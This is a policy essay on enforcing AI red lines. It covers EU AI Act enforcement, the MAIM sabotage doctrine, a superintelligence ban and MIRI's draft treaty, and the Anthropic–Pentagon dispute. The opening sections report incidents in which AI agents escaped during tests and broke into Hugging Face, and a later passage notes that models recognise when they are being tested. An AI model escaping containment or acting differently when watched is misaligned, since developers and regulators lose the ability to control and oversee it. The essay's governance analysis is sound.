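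Nobody has the authority to settle this disagreement. IDAIS wanted states to set up institutions with enforcement powers and to allow market access only to countries whose rules pass an international audit. But its statement doesn't name anyone to judge a breach. A court can award damages to Hugging Face, and the European Commission can decide whether OpenAI broke the AI Act, but neither decision would establish whether the agents crossed the IDAIS line.

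OpenAI paused some training after the break-in, and outside investigators published their findings. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. These responses were voluntary, and no red line required them.

### The EU's first enforcement test

On 29 August 2026, less than a month after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the safety requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. Virkkunen said about 20 companies had received separate requests about copyright, while Mondaq counted more than 30.

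The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission had first judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient. A panel of independent scientists that includes the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio also advised the AI Office.

By early December the Commission had not fined the two companies or opened formal proceedings against them over the incidents. According to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, it planned to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

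The main legal question is whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes during a test. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

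On the official's reading, the AI Office could punish an escape but could do little about a careless test that happened not to lead to one. The threat of a fine would give developers a reason to isolate their tests properly, if they expected the courts to accept this reading.

Politics also affects how believable the threat is. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reported that the investigations could increase tensions with the United States. EU procedures are also slow. The Commission issued its first fine under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million two years after opening proceedings. If the AI cases take as long, OpenAI and Anthropic will have released several new models before either pays a fine.

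### Small steps

Schelling described how a child who is not allowed to swim gets around the ban. The child sits at the edge with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades in a little deeper. No single step seems worth a fight to the parent, and soon the child is swimming.

Suppose that punishing a breach does a government 5 units of harm, through lost trade and political trouble, and that each small breach does 2 units of harm. A government that judges each breach separately will never respond, even after ten breaches have done 20 units of harm. If it counts them together, it will respond to the third, when the total reaches 6. A company or state that knows the government counts this way will probably stop at two.

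The same could happen with the red line on self-improvement. A developer might give a reviewer slightly less time for each new model, or let AI lead a slightly larger share of the research each month. A regulator should therefore keep a running total of breaches and publish in advance how penalties rise with each one. Small automatic fines for the first few would help, because no one would have to decide whether a minor breach is worth a confrontation.

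### The American red line in Syria

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, Barack Obama was asked whether he might use military force there. He said his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that crossing it would change his calculations. He didn't define "a whole bunch" or promise a particular response.

Reports of small gas attacks followed. In June 2013 the White House concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times and killed 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising the rebels more military support. On 21 August a much larger attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The American government put the number at 1,429.

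Obama prepared air strikes but then asked Congress to approve them, and Congress seemed likely to refuse. In September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. The United States did not carry out the strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. International inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

Critics consider this a failure because Obama had set a red line and did not use force when Syria crossed it. They say this taught other governments to ignore American threats, and some connect it to Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later. That connection is hard to prove. The political scientist Daryl Press found that leaders in earlier crises judged an opponent's threats mainly by its current power and interests, not by whether it had kept its word before.

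Obama's defenders reply that the threat of force achieved more than the strikes would have, because the agreement removed most of the chemicals, which bombing could not have destroyed safely. But Syria kept some weapons and used sarin again in 2017, and Donald Trump then ordered a missile strike on a Syrian air base.

Both readings can be partly right. The red line failed to prevent the use of chemical weapons, but the threat of strikes later got most of the stockpile removed. Prevention matters more with frontier AI because a government may not be able to recall an AI system that has escaped its control, whereas it can still surrender chemical weapons after using some of them.

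Obama's wording also made small attacks hard to deal with. Before the Ghouta attack, Syria had used gas several times without provoking an American strike. A clearer line would have covered any use of gas and set smaller responses for smaller attacks.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that doesn't need a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state is about to build a vastly more powerful AI, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they will disable the project before it succeeds. Because each state knows this, it has a reason not to try.

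The sabotage could escalate from secret interference to open cyberattacks and then to the physical destruction of data centres. To deter other states, the threat would only need to be credible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares such sabotage with the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War. Unlike the United States and China today, neither Iran nor Germany could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

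The threat is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten's results suggest that states could see the largest data centres but might miss smaller or hidden ones. States also can't tell what is happening inside a data centre just by seeing the building.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that if states protect their AI projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining way to stop a project is a missile strike. That would be "dangerously unstable", because a state would have to choose between doing nothing and attacking a nuclear power.

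Critics also object that nobody knows what would trigger the sabotage. A nuclear launch is a single event that both sides would recognise, but AI research improves gradually. METR had access to Anthropic's staff and unreleased models, much more than a foreign intelligence service would have, and still could not say for certain whether the company had crossed its own threshold for automated research.

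This uncertainty could lead to an attack that neither side expected. Suppose that a rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm, and that sabotaging the rival's project would do it 20, including the harm from retaliation. The state will attack if it thinks the project has more than a 20% chance of success. The rival might put the chance at 5% and feel safe, while the state puts it at 25% and attacks. If better defences mean that only a missile strike would work, and a strike would do the state 60 units of harm, it will wait until it thinks the chance is above 60%, by which time it may be too late.

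Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would reduce these dangers by having states explain their escalation steps to each other and put data centres far from cities. A clear escalation ladder would reduce misunderstandings about how states would respond, but it doesn't define what would trigger a response. States would still have to agree on what counts as a dangerous project and let each other check, which is most of what a treaty would require.

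Supporters can still argue that sabotage is a last resort if no treaty exists, and that fear of it already makes governments more careful. There is little evidence for or against the second claim, because states rarely reveal what deterred them. The threat of sabotage depends on guessing a rival's progress, so it is much better suited to stopping an obvious rush towards superintelligence than to enforcing a red line that developers could cross in small steps.

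## Which policy mistakes a red line can rule out

A fine or a threat of sabotage may deter a company or a rival state from building a dangerous system. But governments make many of the policy mistakes that raise the risk from frontier AI, and they also set the penalties, so a red line on government conduct has to bind the people who would normally enforce it.

Many policy mistakes are poorly suited to prohibition because the same act can be a mistake one year and sensible the next. Export controls, for example, can reduce the danger or add to it, and officials could not tell in advance which ones a ban on harmful controls would forbid. A red line can rule out only acts that people can recognise when they happen, such as passing a certain kind of law or running a certain kind of project.

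### Four tests

Four questions help to decide which of those acts deserve a red line:

- Can an outsider see the breach? If only the government knows about it, nobody can object.
- Is there a case where the act would be right? A red line forbids it in that case too.
- Who could enforce the line against a government? It might be a court, a legislature or another state.
- Would a weaker tool do as well? An expiry date or a duty to give reasons leaves more room for judgement.

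| Candidate red line | Can an outsider see a breach? | Could the act be right? | Who could enforce it? | Would a weaker tool do? | Suited to a red line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence until stated conditions are met | Partly, by watching chips and training | Yes, if the system would have been safe | Only other powerful states | Probably not, if the danger is real | Yes, by treaty |
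| No preemption without a replacement standard | Yes | Sometimes | Nobody, against Congress | Yes, an expiry date | No |
| No frontier AI rule without a review date | Yes | Rarely | Courts, against agencies only | Yes, a default review clause | No |
| No developer as sole judge of its own compliance | Yes | Rarely | Regulators and courts | No | Yes |
| No regulator funded at a company's discretion | Yes, from its accounts | Rarely | Auditors and the legislature | No | Yes |
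| No secret frontier project without legislative oversight | Only through insiders | Hardly ever | The legislature, through the budget | No | Yes |
| No mass domestic surveillance | Usually only after a leak | Depends on the definition | Courts, if someone can prove harm | Partly, warrants | Yes, once defined |

### No superintelligence until it is safe

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would end only when there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and control it, and strong public support. This would remove the incentive to race toward superintelligence, which is the most dangerous version of the AI race.

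The statement's signatories at its release in October 2025 included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that the first 50,000 or so signatories included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The Future of Life Institute later counted more than 71,000 signatures. In the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The gap is wide, although campaigners' polls tend to favour the campaign.

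Unlike the Global Call, the statement specifies what it would ban, but its conditions for lifting the ban are much less definite. If "broad scientific consensus" meant agreement among nine in ten experts, slightly more than a tenth of them could keep the ban in place forever. If it meant two-thirds, keeping the ban would take more than a third. The statement doesn't define who counts as an expert, whether that includes researchers whose employer would profit, or which country's public has to agree.

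Another objection is that scientists can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building it. Supporters can reply that researchers would learn from weaker systems, which is partly why Dario Amodei now thinks an extra year or two would help. That reply depends on stronger systems behaving like weaker ones, which is harder to assume because some models recognise when they are being tested.

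A ban on superintelligence also comes too late if inspectors have to wait until the system exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, tried to solve this problem in a draft treaty in late 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states with these rules:

- Members ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24.
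- Owners of more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide must keep it in monitored facilities.
- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.
- People may go on using existing AI systems that are safe.
- Members may take protective action against a state that threatens to break the ban, which could include disabling its chips.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a group of chips too small to monitor could not quickly complete a forbidden run.

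The most obvious objection to the treaty is that it forbids far more than superintelligence. Its limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the EU's threshold, so it would stop developers from training almost any new frontier model. MIRI answers that nobody knows where the danger begins, so the limit must be well below it. Better methods also make a fixed limit less strict over time. If they cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third every year, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. The treaty therefore has to restrict research as well.

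The restriction on research is the hardest part to defend. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to read scientists' work to decide whether an idea brings superintelligence closer. They would also gain great power over a technology that many industries use, and a government could abuse that power against its competitors. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

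A country that adopted this line alone could lose its lead without stopping anyone else, so even a careful government might sometimes think it right to break the line. A treaty that binds the main rivals removes some of these cases. If a permanent loss of control is a serious possibility, the line belongs in a treaty that also limits training, and inspectors would check those limits. The statement is best read as a goal for that treaty. Someone who thinks the danger is remote should prefer a weaker tool, such as the waiting period Amodei proposed.

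### Two lines against lock-in

Congress passes statutes in public, so everyone would see if it preempted state AI laws without replacing them. But a law against doing so would last only until a majority wanted to break it, because a later act of Congress overrides an earlier one, and a constitutional amendment to forbid it is unrealistic. Congress could also comply with the ban by writing a federal standard that requires almost nothing.

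Preemption without a replacement might sometimes be right. Suppose two states pass contradictory rules for the same training run, and Congress needs six months to write a better one. Congress could suspend both rules for six months, and they would take effect again if it hadn't acted by then. An automatic expiry date therefore prevents most of the harm from such preemption while still allowing it in cases like this.

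An executive order can't override state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution, and a state can go to court if the president tries. The president therefore already faces a stricter limit than Congress, which is a good reason to apply the prohibition to the executive and require only an expiry date when Congress overrides state law.

A red line requiring review dates has the same weakness against legislatures, but a legislature can impose it on ministers and agencies. Similarly, a British law of 2015 generally requires ministers who make regulations for business to provide for a review at least every five years, or explain why a review would not be appropriate. This is weaker than a red line but probably better, since omitting a review clause shouldn't invalidate an emergency security rule.

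### Two lines against capture

The line against letting a developer be the sole judge of its own compliance does well on all four tests. Outsiders can see whether another body had to approve a decision. A regulator can enforce the line against developers, and a court can enforce it against a regulator that ignores its own statute. The line would have required someone other than OpenAI to approve the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

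A weaker tool, such as requiring developers to publish their own assessments, would be less effective. Anthropic published its February risk report, but the gaps in the report's reasoning became clear only when METR reviewed it.

The line's one serious difficulty is that it stops every release if no qualified assessor is available, the problem Kevin Frazier described with his imaginary medical start-up. The law should therefore apply only to frontier models and require the regulator to do the assessment itself if nobody else can. It should also forbid the developer from choosing a friendly assessor or dismissing an unfriendly one, since the developer would then in effect still be judging its own model.

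Legislatures can easily ban regulators from taking money that a company is free to withhold. American agencies already need Congress's permission to add outside money to their budgets. A compulsory levy is different because the company must pay even if the regulator rules against it. A regulator that needs a developer's consent to test its models is almost as dependent as one that relies on voluntary payments, so the law should also require developers to provide access.

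### Secret projects and surveillance

In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington state that was making plutonium for the Manhattan Project. The secretary of war persuaded him to drop the inquiry. The project eventually cost about $2 billion, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

A government might have good reasons to keep a frontier AI project secret, because publicity could help thieves and alarm rivals, but hiding the project from every legislator is much harder to justify. American presidents already have to report covert operations to the intelligence committees of Congress or, in extraordinary cases, to eight of its leaders. Congress could apply a similar rule to frontier AI and refuse to fund any project that breaks it.

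Telling a few legislators about a secret AI project is not enough for oversight. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller received a secret briefing on a surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt unable to evaluate what he had heard. Oversight of a secret AI project would need technical staff with security clearance and access to the test results.

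The surveillance programme also shows why a line against mass surveillance is hard to enforce. The National Security Agency began it in 2001, and the public learned of it from a newspaper in 2005. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't prove that the government would monitor them. Four months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015.

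The labour needed to analyse people's data has limited mass surveillance without any law having to do so, and AI removes that limit. If an analyst needs an hour to read one person's messages, purchases and movements, checking 340 million people once a year would take about 170,000 analysts. An AI system that did it for ten cents a person would cost $34 million. Much of the information may be legal to collect or buy, so a ban must cover combining and analysing it as well as gathering it. The ban must also define "mass", because otherwise a government could describe almost any search as targeted.

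### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold this line against the U.S. government. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed Anthropic's models on its systems under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

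In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

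Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some six months to phase them out. Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company.

The department's argument was about control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In a memo, Emil Michael, a senior official, warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during fighting and said it had asked for a role in approving operations. Michael later said Anthropic had told officials in a meeting that they would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. This worry is fair, because a commander shouldn't have to phone a supplier during a battle, and voters can't remove the supplier's chief executive.

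Anthropic replied that it can't see the department's requests to Claude, or change or shut down a model after delivery. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process. She found the government's stated fears hard to believe. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose a different supplier, as MeriTalk reported.

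A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, when it reviewed a second designation made under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the other covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. It accepted Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

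The majority rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported.

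Both courts' descriptions of whether Anthropic can enforce its limits can be accurate, though they seem to conflict, because the company can't interfere with a model that the department already runs but can train the next one to refuse. Its ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though nobody has shown any malice. The department also tests each new model before using it, which gives it a chance to find such refusals before they occur in battle.

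The department can therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but the September ruling doesn't cover the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had since 2018 reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Frazier, who fears excessive AI regulation, criticises the September ruling in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the judges relied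 on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

### What a company can hold

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and it gave the appeals court evidence that doing so might cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. But a company's red line covers only its own products. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic.

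Suppose five companies could do the work and each has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33%. In practice it may be lower, because each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the remaining companies.

Anthropic's restrictions also failed the visibility test, because the company couldn't directly see how the department used Claude and might have learned of a breach only from a leak. Since the department asked for lawful uses, the outcome depends heavily on what the law allows. A statute against mass surveillance with AI would apply to every supplier and to the government's own systems. It would also address the department's fair complaint that a private company shouldn't decide.

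### Limits that governments already accept

Lin could rule against the government because the Constitution forbids it to punish people for their speech or take away their rights without a fair process. These prohibitions are the closest thing the United States has to red lines on its own conduct. Amending them takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the president can't dismiss the judges who apply them. But they work best when the victim knows about the breach. People under secret surveillance can't read the orders against them, as Anthropic could on social media.

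Limits that a government can cancel by itself are much weaker. Randolph and Rotenberg describe Biden administration guidance that told federal agencies to stop using AI systems that affect safety or rights if they failed to meet minimum practices. The Trump administration replaced that guidance in April 2025, about a year after it came out. Randolph and Rotenberg also cite a UN resolution, backed by the United States, that asks states to stop using AI that can't comply with human rights law, but no court enforces the resolution.

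Conflict-of-interest law applies to officials individually. An American federal employee can go to prison for taking part in a decision that affects her own finances, and disclosure forms help others notice such conflicts. But the criminal ban doesn't cover the president, the vice-president or members of Congress. A rule against company influence over AI regulators would need to cover the people who appoint those regulators too.

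Central bank independence works partly because breaking it is expensive. Investors who expect politicians to control interest rates may demand more for their loans, so interference can raise a government's borrowing costs within days. Courts also protect that independence. When Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in August 2025, they let her stay in office while she sued. Markets don't react as quickly when a government lets an AI developer judge itself, so AI rules would depend more on courts.

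Even a strong limit can be less effective if it is too narrow. The EU's treaties forbid the European Central Bank from lending directly to governments, and changing them requires every member state to agree. But the bank has bought trillions of euros' worth of government bonds from investors, and the EU's highest court allowed it. A ban on secret frontier projects could fail similarly if a government paid a company to run the project.

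A rule can go unenforced when those who break it help to judge the breach. The EU limits budget deficits to 3% of a country's yearly output. Anyone can check the figures, and the rules provide for fines. But after France and Germany exceeded the limit in the early 2000s, the member states' finance ministers voted in November 2003 to suspend the penalty procedure. No country has ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit. A treaty on superintelligence would have the same weakness if the United States and China could vote on their own breaches.
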